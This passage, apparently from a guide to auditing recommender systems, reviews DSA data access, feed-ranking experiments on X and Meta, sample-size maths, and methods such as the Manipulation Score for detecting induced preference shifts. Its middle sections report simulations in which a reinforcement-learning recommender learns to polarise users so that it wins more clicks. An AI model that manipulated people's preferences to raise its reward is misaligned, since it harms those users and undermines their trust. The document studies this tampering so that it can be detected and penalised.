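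The EU has tried to restore researchers' access to platform data by law. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it provides two routes to access. *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes both routes. It is published by Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator in Ireland, where most of the big platforms have their European base.

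Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts anyone can see, under Article 40(12). To get data that only the company holds, they apply under Article 40(4) to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to minors or to fundamental rights. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data.

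These conditions exclude commercial auditors and product teams from the Article 40(4) route. They also make it unlikely that a proposal to study whether a feed manipulates people would succeed as it stands. A proposal to measure whether the feed keeps serving self-harm videos to teenagers who reject them fits the law much better.

The Article 40(4) route opened in October 2025. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported in May 2026 that no researcher had obtained access through it. Regulators had received 49 applications by then, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They still had not approved any by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, cited in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital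 Services Act* (2026).

Part of the delay comes from careful vetting, with several rounds of questions and a separate application for each platform. Applicants also have to say which data they want without knowing what exists. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as superficial. Platforms can suggest conditions for access, but under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex these suggestions do not bind the regulator.

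The public-data route is older, and the European Commission has enforced it by opening several proceedings and fining X. But *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which combines a survey with interviews of 19 researchers, reports that researchers still have significant problems getting social media data under the Act. Platforms also disagree about which data count as public.

Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which would be especially useful here. A company that has randomised millions of users may know the effect of a ranking change far more precisely than any outsider could measure it. The Amazon documents show how much such records can reveal, although they came to light only through an FTC lawsuit.

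Article 40 will soon apply to chatbots too. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in 2026, and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for complying with the extra duties. Researchers should then be able to apply for its data, even if Article 25's ban on manipulative interfaces doesn't cover it. For now, an auditor with a deadline would be wise to plan to use test accounts and donated data, and to treat any data obtained through Article 40(4) as extra.

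### Engagement against stated preference

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recorded Twitter users' feeds and also asked them whether they wanted what the platform's ranking selected. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed an extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed while hiding them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

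The study's results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary. The algorithm chose tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility between political camps (0.24 SD) than the chronological tweets did. Its selection also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). Readers valued the algorithm's selection slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but valued its political tweets less (0.18 SD).

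Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological feed did. For politics, some of that extra time therefore came from showing tweets that readers said they would rather not see. This comes closer to evidence of manipulation than a count of angry posts, because it compares the feed with what users said they wanted. It isn't conclusive, since people may enjoy more outrage than they admit in a survey.

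Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by what each person said they wanted. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's version, mostly because it removed tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that follows stated wishes may therefore be more agreeable and more one-sided. However, this was a weak test of the idea because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement.

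The study did not change anyone's Twitter feed. Each participant rated tweets from both feeds, which makes the comparison efficient, but the ratings measure immediate reactions, not whether they lasted until the next day. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general.

### Reranking X in the browser

Researchers have to change a feed to learn whether it changes the people who use it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed their ten-day experiment.

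Participants installed a browser extension and used X on a computer. Whenever they opened the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and marked the post if it contained at least four. The server then returned the feed in a new order. The process took about three seconds when the feed first opened, and the control groups had the same delay, so the delay could not explain any difference between the groups.

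For the first three days, the extension didn't change the feed. For the next seven, it moved the marked posts far down the feed for one treatment group, which cut exposure to them by about 91%, and showed another treatment group more of them than usual. The team had no access to X's full stock of posts, so it took the extra ones from other participants' feeds. Each treatment group had its own control group.

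Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate this to about three years of change in American polarisation, a comparison that makes a shift of about two points in a hundred sound large. Both intervals come close to zero. But the effects run in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them, and they appeared after only a week.

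About 74% of participants said the extension had no effect on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This is direct evidence that reordering a feed can shift people's feelings covertly. Because participants did not notice the reordering, they are also less likely to have simply given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The experiment found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, so a platform might be able to demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. However, a company of X's size would care about losses too small to detect in a sample of 1,256 people.

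The experiment tested the researchers' ranking. It shows that this kind of content affects people, and therefore that a ranking could affect them. Researchers would need a comparison with the algorithm as X runs it to learn whether that algorithm makes people more hostile than some other feed would.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues made that comparison in the experiment that supplied the donated feeds. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. X let users choose between the two feeds at the time, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation.

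Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one in which some chronological-feed users had the algorithm turned on and another in which some algorithmic-feed users had it turned off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to have an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president (40.9% against 33.4%). An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 SD. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

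Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any political attitude, even though about three times as many people took part in that comparison. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of the accounts people follow. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. People still follow the accounts the algorithm introduced after it is switched off, so the chronological feed continues to show those accounts' posts.

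This is probably the study's most useful result for an auditor, because it means a test that only switches the algorithm off can find nothing while a real effect remains. The asymmetry may also arise because people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed respond differently. It remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but no survey measures every relevant difference.

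To call the shift manipulative, an auditor would also need to find out whether users knew what the feed was promoting, and whether they would have accepted it if they had known.

European auditors can use a similar switch, because the largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of EU data protection authorities, say that platforms should present the options equally, not nudge people towards profiling, and stop collecting data to profile a user while the other option is active. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to each option, as Gauthier and colleagues did with the tabs on X. They could also count the steps needed to reach each option to test whether platforms follow the guidance on nudging.

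### The 2020 Meta experiments

The result on switching off changes how to interpret what was once the leading study in this field. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The change altered the political content users saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes over up to three months. The experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, but many readers took the result to mean that feed algorithms matter little in politics.

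In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues raised the more specific objection that Meta had changed Facebook's algorithm during the study. The company had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed, which the control group used. The original researchers stood by their findings.

Both sides can be right. The two groups used Facebook over the same weeks, so random assignment still makes the comparison between them valid. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, so it is much weaker evidence about Facebook in an ordinary month.

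Experiments that randomise individual users also cannot detect how a ranking changes what people post. If a ranking rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and these then reach everyone, including the control group. Milli and colleagues raise this point about the Meta study and about their own. Such experiments measure a feed's effect on one reader, on a platform that the algorithm has already shaped.

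### How many users an experiment needs

Small effects require large samples, and auditors often discover this too late. Suppose a shop's recommender may be steering people towards its own brand. With a neutral ranking, 20% of shoppers choose the promoted item, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 22%. The number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

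Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold of significance. The value of $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means four chances in five of detecting the rise if it is real. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.16 + 0.1716)}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

A standard correction for counting whole people raises the required sample to about 6,600 shoppers per group, or 13,200 in all. A large shop could run that test in an afternoon. An outside team that paid each participant $20, as Piccardi and colleagues did, would spend $264,000 on payments alone.

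The required sample grows quickly under realistic conditions. Halving the effect, to a rise from 20% to 21%, roughly quadruples the sample to nearly 26,000 per group. If 15% of the people assigned to the promoted ranking never use it, the measured rise shrinks from 2 points to 1.7, and the auditor needs about 9,100 people per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, the auditor must recruit 8,250 people to get 6,600 completed cases.

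Some study designs need fewer participants. Milli and colleagues compared each reader's responses to two sets of tweets, which removes most of the variation between readers. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their feelings before and after the intervention, using a 100-point scale because it gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. They also ran a pilot with 70 people to estimate the sample size they needed.

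The formula also helps in reading other people's results. The part of the X experiment that switched the algorithm on had about 600 people in each group. At that size, a yes-or-no question to which about 20% answer yes has 80% power only for gaps of at least six or seven percentage points. The reported gap on the question about the Trump investigations was 5.5 points. Underpowered studies tend to overestimate the effects that reach significance, so the true gap may well be smaller. The index that combines all the political questions is firmer evidence than any single answer.

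### Signs that a test has gone wrong

Each of these methods can fail and still produce results that look plausible. The table lists the usual failures and a sign of each that an auditor can look for in the data.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic accounts | The script watches more of one subject than any real user in donated data | Replay real histories, or copy their mix of subjects |
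| Personalisation noise | Identical accounts differ as much as the accounts under comparison | Run more accounts at the same hours and repeat the test |
| Short exposure | The effect is still growing on the last day, or has gone by the follow-up survey | Run for longer, and survey again some weeks later |
| Platform changes | The control group's feed shifts partway through | Save control feeds every day and compare groups only over the same dates |
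| Self-selected donors | Donors differ from other users in age, politics or device | Recruit from a panel that also has data on those who refuse |

A short study can overstate or understate a recommender's effects. In the browser experiment, participants who saw fewer hostile posts were about five points less angry while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. A study that stopped at the first measurement would have made the effect look more lasting than it was. Ten days is also too short to see people change whom they follow, which seems to be how X's algorithm had its most durable influence. Measuring shifts in preference over months requires different methods, which use logs and simulations.

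Self-selection begins before anyone donates data. On one of Piccardi and colleagues' two recruitment sites, 4,293 people began the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension, mostly because the others were on phones or unsupported browsers. The team then excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. That was reasonable for a study of political posts, but the results apply to politically engaged desktop users, and most people use X on a phone. Statistical weighting can correct for age or party, but not for the absence of phone users' feeds.

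Platform changes are the hardest failure for an outsider to spot, because a company can alter its ranking at any time without telling anyone. Daily records from the control group at least show that something has changed. Platform changes also mean that a result applies only to the period tested. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm in the summer of 2023, and the company has since reworked its ranking. The experiment is strong evidence that a feed algorithm can shift political opinions, but researchers would have to repeat it to learn what X's feed does today.

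## Measuring changes in preference from logs and simulations

If someone watches more crime dramas this month than last, they may have come to like them more, or the service may just be showing more of them. Viewing figures can't separate the two, because viewing depends on both what people want and what is on offer. An induced preference shift is the part of a change in someone's preferences that a recommender caused. Experiments with randomised feeds give the best evidence of such shifts, but outsiders can rarely run them for more than a few weeks, and they expose real people to the ranking under test. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate shifts from existing logs, or to predict them in simulation before a company releases a new system.

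Changes in preference are easier to identify when the options stay the same. Suppose a streaming service shows every user the same test page of twenty titles once a month. A user who picks crime dramas from that page more often than before has probably changed their taste, whatever the rest of the feed contains. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far an AI system may shift people's preferences, suggests comparing choices in a fixed context when researchers can't observe preferences directly. Ordinary logs have no such test page, so most methods infer tastes from everyday behaviour.

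### Does the system gain from changing people?

Before measuring anything, an auditor can check whether changing users would increase the system's reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes how to do this with a causal influence diagram. Its nodes represent the system's decision, the facts about the world that matter to the outcome, and the reward that training maximises. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second.

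For a simple feed, the decision is which posts to show and the reward is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. But posts may also change the reader's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, which gives a second path:

$$\text{posts shown} \longrightarrow \text{user's opinions} \longrightarrow \text{clicks}$$

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an incentive to control something exactly when a path runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. In their example, emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

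If the diagram is right and has no such path, the auditor can rule out the incentive. Finding a path is much weaker evidence, because the arrows don't show how large the effects are. The posts might hardly affect opinions, or a change in opinions might bring too few extra clicks to matter. The check also ignores side effects, since a system can change its users' tastes even if it gains nothing by doing so.

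### Why the time horizon matters

Whether a system gains by changing a user's preferences often depends on how far ahead it counts its rewards. Suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing post annoys them enough to raise their click rate on left-wing posts by 5 percentage points. Showing one right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks now but adds 0.05 for every left-wing post shown later. A system that scores only the next click would never show it. A system that adds up clicks over 30 posts would gain 29 × 0.05, or 1.45 clicks, by showing it first and left-wing posts afterward, which is more than the 0.3 it loses.

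Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard reinforcement learning algorithm would discover this kind of strategy. Such algorithms learn by trial and error to maximise their total reward, and they report that platforms such as Facebook have begun to use them for recommendation. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Users who saw posts from the opposing side became more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%.

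With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which few of them clicked but which made them more partisan, and later exploited that partisanship by showing them left-wing posts. It exploited all the simulated users in this way except the centrist. An auditor who saw only the second quarter would probably have concluded that the recommender was performing poorly.

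Kasirzadeh and Evans did not instruct the system to polarise anyone, but they programmed their simulated users to react to recommendations by becoming polarised. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use such a weakness if it exists, but it can't show that real users have it. Their definitions separate the two questions. A system can learn to tamper with users if doing so would raise its reward, but it exploits that possibility only if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's tastes.

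Shortening the horizon removes this reason to tamper, but the company's own decisions can bring a long horizon back. If engineers test several versions of a feed and keep whichever holds users longest over three months, they are selecting for lasting effects on users, even if each version only predicts the next click.

Everitt and colleagues propose changing the recommender's reward. A separate model predicts what the original user would have clicked on, and the recommender is rewarded based on those predictions, so it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hiding an incentive rather than removing it by limiting what the system can affect.

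*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that the fix depends on how engineers build the user model. If they train it on people whom the recommender has already influenced, that influence can still affect the reward, and a diagram that omits this path makes the system look safer than it is. If they never update the model, a user who becomes interested in politics on their own keeps getting a feed based on their old interests.

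### A toy case with four baselines

Once there is reason to suspect a shift, the auditor has to decide how much of it to attribute to the recommender. Take a user who starts with a 0.6 chance of picking a crime drama from the fixed test page. After six months with the recommender, the chance is 0.9. With random recommendations, it would have risen to 0.7 anyway, perhaps because everyone was talking about a new detective series. The shift attributable to the recommender is

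$$(0.9 - 0.6) - (0.7 - 0.6) = 0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$$

and not the 0.3 that a before-and-after comparison would give. The starting value cancels out, so everything depends on the baseline. The other values below are equally hypothetical.

| Baseline | Taste after six months under the baseline | Shift attributed to the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste stays as it was | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Random recommendations | 0.70 | 0.20 |
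| The same list of popular titles for everyone | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| No streaming service | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The popular list is the right comparison for a product team considering turning off personalisation, and it suggests that doing so would change little. The last row is the right one for judging what the whole service has done to this viewer. The choice of baseline can also be abused. A company can make its influence look small by comparing its recommender with one that does nearly the same thing, and a critic can make it look large by assuming that people never change. An auditor should preferably report results for more than one baseline.

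Averages can also hide changes in individual users' preferences. If two users start with the same taste for crime dramas, and the recommender raises one's by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2, the average shift is zero even though their tastes have moved apart.

Auditors have to estimate the baseline figures, and some claims about them are easier to support than others. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) divides audit measures into associational, interventional and counterfactual. The 0.3 is associational because it only describes what happened. An average of 0.2 across many users would be interventional if it came from replacing the recommender. A claim about what this viewer would have wanted is counterfactual, which is the hardest kind to support.

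### Predicting a shift before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a four-step method for estimating the missing baseline with a model of the user.

The first is to learn from past logs how tastes develop. For each user, the logs contain the lists of items shown, $s$, and the items chosen, $x$. A neural network reads this history and estimates the user's next preferences, $u$. It never sees anyone's preferences, so the researchers train it on choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices:

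$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\; P(u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

The last factor is the network's estimate of the user's preferences after $t$ steps. The factor before it is the assumed choice rule, under which users tend to pick whatever best matches their preferences, with some randomness. Training adjusts the network until the choices people actually made become likely.

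Next, the researchers simulate a new recommender, $\pi$. It shows the simulated user a list, the user model predicts a choice, and that choice joins the history for the next round. By repeating this many times, the researchers estimate how tastes would develop under a system that no real person has used.

The third step compares those tastes with a "safe" shift, meaning one that the researchers trust not to be particularly harmful. They use two. One keeps the user's initial preferences fixed, and the other is the shift that random recommendations would produce, which they call the natural preference shift. Their measure of the gap is

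$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item chosen at step $t$ under the new recommender, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. The product $x_t^{\top}u_t$ measures how well an item suits a set of preferences, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over simulated users. A large $D$ means that users like the items they get only because their preferences have changed. $D$ is negative if the items would have suited the safe preferences better, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

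Finally, the researchers retrain the recommender with a penalty for the gap. In their experiments, they give equal weight to how well its items suit the user's current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes that random recommendations would have produced. Apart from a constant factor, this is equivalent to maximising engagement minus a third of each of the two gaps.

The experiments compared systems that looked only one step ahead with systems that used reinforcement learning to look further. The table shows the total value of the items each system served, measured under three sets of preferences.

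| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty had the highest engagement, but its items had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. It had pushed most users towards the same narrow range of tastes. The one-step system did the same to a lesser degree, so a short horizon did not prevent these shifts. With the penalty, the long-horizon system served items that suited users' original tastes well. Its engagement was about 30% lower than without the penalty, but only 8% lower than that of the unpenalised one-step system.

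These results come from simulated users, because Carroll and colleagues needed to know users' true preferences to check the method. They deliberately made some tastes more predictable, and therefore more rewarding for the recommender, than others. The figures in the table also assume perfect knowledge of how tastes change. When the researchers trained the unpenalised long-horizon system on their learned user model, that model gave it a combined score of 7.17 on the three measures, more than twice its true score of 3.36. The learned model still ranked the penalised system well ahead. It may therefore be good enough for choosing between two recommenders, but an auditor shouldn't quote its estimate as the size of a shift.

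### The Manipulation Score

Carroll and colleagues test one recommender at a time against its effect on tastes. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark for comparing algorithms, to find out whether those that win more clicks do so by understanding users better or by exploiting them. The benchmark has four stages:

1. Calculate each simulated user's initial preference for every item by offering the items one at a time, so that neighbouring items can't affect the answer.
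2. Collect training data by showing the users lists from some starting strategy.
3. Train the algorithm under test on those data, and let it make recommendations to the same users.
4. Calculate how far its results depart from the users' initial preferences.

The fourth stage uses two familiar quantities. The click-through rate, $\text{CTR}$, is the average chance that a user clicks on an item in the list. The favourite click-through ratio, $\text{FCTR}$, is the share of clicks that go to items the user liked best at the start. The Manipulation Score compares both with an "unbiased" list, which puts items in order of initial preference:

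$$\text{ManiScore} = \exp\left( \max\left\{\frac{\text{FCTR}_U - \text{FCTR}_D}{\text{FCTR}_U + \text{FCTR}_D},\, 0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{\text{CTR}_D - \text{CTR}_U}{\text{CTR}_U + \text{CTR}_D},\, 0\right\} \right)$$

The subscript $D$ refers to the list under test, and $U$ to the unbiased list. The score is 1 if the list under test neither increases clicks nor shifts them away from favourites. It can't exceed $e^2$, or about 7.4.

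One of their examples uses the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar one look better. A traveller's favourite option is fast but expensive. The alternatives are a slow, cheap option and a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one. The favourite gets 50% of the clicks when it is at the top of the list. When the cheap option and its decoy are at the top, the favourite's share falls to 24%, while the click rate rises only from 25.6% to 26.4%. The formula gives a score of 1.44 if the favourite-first list is taken as the unbiased one.

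For a more realistic test, Zhu and colleagues used a model of user clicks trained on records of web searches. They trained three ranking algorithms on a mixture of data, half of it from unbiased lists and half from lists arranged to win as many clicks as possible. These are the results they released in 2022:

| Ranking | Click rate | Clicks on favourites | Manipulation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
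| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Arranged for the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

SetRank, which accounts for how the items in a list affect one another, got more clicks than the other two algorithms. But fewer of those clicks went to favourites than with DeepFM, which scores each item separately. A product team looking only at click rates would have seen an improvement.

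The training data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. All three algorithms became more manipulative as the share of data from click-maximising lists rose, and SetRank was especially sensitive. A company that replaces a manipulative recommender could therefore make the new one manipulative too by training it on the old logs.

Any list that ranks people's favourites low raises the Manipulation Score, even if it gets no extra clicks. In these results, LambdaFM scored higher than SetRank despite having a lower click rate and a lower share of clicks on favourites, so it was arguably just a worse recommender. An auditor should look at click rate and the share of clicks on favourites separately, and suspect manipulation mainly when the click rate rises as that share falls.

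The Manipulation Score applies to a single list. For changes over several rounds, the benchmark uses a second measure, Preference Shift, which compares a user's ranked list of favourites at the start, $L_0$, with the list after round $r$:

$$\text{PS}_r = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|L_{0,:d} \cap L_{r,:d}|}{d}$$

The fraction is the share of the top $d$ items that the two lists have in common, and $p$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much extra weight the highest places get. The measure is 0 when the favourites have stayed the same and 1 when the two lists have nothing in common.

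In a test with a user model built from the records of NetEase, a Chinese games company, the strategy most heavily geared to getting clicks produced a Preference Shift of 0.77. A strategy that always followed users' initial preferences produced 0.65, so the excess over that baseline was only about 0.12. Zhu and colleagues conclude from such tests that real users can be manipulated, but the users in the tests were models trained on real data. The tests are better evidence about which algorithms deserve suspicion than about how far anyone's tastes have moved.

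### Barrier-to-Exit on Amazon

Logs of real behaviour avoid the need for simulated users. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), Rakova and Chowdhury proposed Barrier-to-Exit, a measure of the effort a user must make before a system registers a change in their preferences. They demonstrated it on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to a commercial system, using public ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018.

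The calculation starts with a user's apparent preference for a category, such as thrillers, in each period:

$$c_t^i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} m_{tj}^i\, r_{tj}$$

Here $r_{tj}$ is the number of stars the user gave to book $j$ in period $t$, and $m_{tj}^i$, between 0 and 1, is how well that book fits category $i$. The user's normal range is the average of recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations. A user counts as having changed preference when their score goes from above this range to below it. The Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between:

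$$\text{Barrier-to-Exit} = \sum_{\tau \in (t_X,\, t_Y)} c_\tau^i$$

where $t_X$ is when the score was above the range, $t_Y$ is when it fell below, and the sum includes only scores inside the range. Suppose the range runs from 2 to 10. A reader whose scores for thrillers go 11, 8, 6, 5, 1 has a barrier of 19, while one whose scores go 11, 6, 1 has a barrier of 6.

After adjusting for the number of ratings each user made, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the twenty years. The trend was highly statistically significant, though Rystrøm says it is not a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

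The study observed ratings, not recommendations, and Amazon probably learns more from what people browse and buy than from the stars they award. A reader may also take a long time to leave a category because they lost interest slowly, without any resistance from the system. And because the barrier is a sum of star ratings, it would rise if reviewers became more generous. Comparing the results with those from a bookshop without personalised recommendations would help to rule out these explanations, but the study had no such baseline.

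The measure also leaves out nearly all of the dataset's roughly 15 million users. Around 350,000 had made more than 20 ratings, and only about 50,000 of those had changed preference in the required way. The measure excludes occasional customers and people who buy books without rating them. The most serious omission is readers who never left a category. If a recommender held some people's tastes completely in place, they would have no Barrier-to-Exit value, and the average would describe only those who managed to leave.

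### When the system has shaped the evidence

Rystrøm's data end in 2018, and the methods of Carroll and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues are now several years old. Much of the newer work addresses the objection that, in all three cases, researchers infer preferences from behaviour the system helped to produce. When a recommender's predictions improve, the log can look the same whatever the cause. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains that the recommender may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed, or the recommender may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

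A field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) also suggests that temporarily promoting a category can increase how much of it a user watches later, even if their taste never changed. A recommender that predicts a user dislikes a category rarely shows it, and so collects little evidence that could correct the prediction. If the platform promotes the category for a few weeks, the user's responses provide that evidence, and the recommender may keep showing more of the category after the promotion ends. The user then watches more of it than before, which someone reading the log could easily mistake for successful persuasion.

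One response is to include the recommender's influence in the statistical model. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) does this for Netflix. It estimates what people would choose under different catalogues and recommendations, while separating their preferences from the effect of prominent placement.

Another approach is to keep better logs. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that platforms record, alongside each item shown, another item the algorithm could have shown instead, and the probability of showing each. Many recommenders involve some randomness, so chance decides which of the two a user sees, and ordinary use produces many small experiments. The method works even if unmeasured traits affect both what users like and which pair of items they might see. Platforms could often collect this data without any extra contact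 with users, so a regulator could reasonably request it. However, the method is best suited to measuring the effect of seeing one item instead of another, and a taste that develops over hundreds of recommendations would be harder to trace.

### When the simulated users are wrong

A simulation can only reveal weaknesses that its simulated users have. When Carroll and colleagues gave their model a somewhat inaccurate rule for how people choose, its estimates remained fairly accurate. They also found that less accurate rules predicted users' choices less well, so a company could notice the problem in its own data. But a model that predicts choices well under the current recommender may not do so under a new one that leads users to preferences absent from the logs. Logs from several very different recommenders would make the simulation more trustworthy.

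Many researchers now use language models to simulate users, which makes the behaviour more lifelike but also introduces new errors. These simulators typically give each user tastes and an activity level, on the assumption that activity affects only how long the user browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that the activity level also changed what the simulated users engaged with, which distorted their satisfaction scores. An auditor who compared simulated heavy and light users might therefore find a difference in taste that came entirely from the simulator. A simple check is to change only the activity level, keep the recommendations the same, and see whether the user's choices from a fixed menu change.

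### When people change anyway

Earlier simulations often assumed passive users, who consume whatever the system recommends and are always influenced by it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who deliberately avoid some recommendations and whose opinions tend to drift back towards a starting point after a temporary change. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the model to social networks and compares recommendation policies by how far opinions drift and how well the policies serve users. If real people react in these ways, a measurement taken straight after heavy exposure could overstate the lasting shift, and a model with passive users could overstate it further.

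Many lasting shifts in preference are welcome, so a system that penalised every move away from users' initial tastes would serve them badly. If recommenders were judged by their users' new tastes instead, any system that made people easier to please would score well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight ways of setting an AI system's objective when people's preferences can change, and found that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

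*Constructive Alignment* offers a compromise in the form of an influence budget. If $\Delta_t$ is the gap at time $t$ between users' expected preferences under the recommender and under a baseline, the rule is

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

where $B$ is the total influence allowed over the period. A second limit caps the shift in any single step. Under the budget, a gap of 0.05 that lasts four months uses up as much as a gap of 0.2 that lasts one month. This lets tastes develop while restricting how much the system can push them, but somebody still has to set $B$ and choose the baseline, and the right baseline depends partly on the user's age and culture. A fifteen-year-old's tastes change quickly with or without a recommender, so a baseline taken from adults would blame the system for some ordinary growing up.

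## Experiments on people using conversational AI

A simulated user reacts only in the ways its designers allow, so researchers eventually have to test real people. This is easier with a chatbot than with a social media feed. Outside researchers can't change X's ranking model, but they can pay to use the models behind most chatbots, write their own system prompts, and give two groups of people assistants that differ in only one way. However, this tests the researchers' own chatbot rather than the one a company has released.

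### How to set up a test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a travel assistant can steer people towards hotels that pay it commission. A sound experiment would go roughly as follows:

1. Before recruiting anyone, write down the main outcome, the comparisons and the sample size, and register them publicly.
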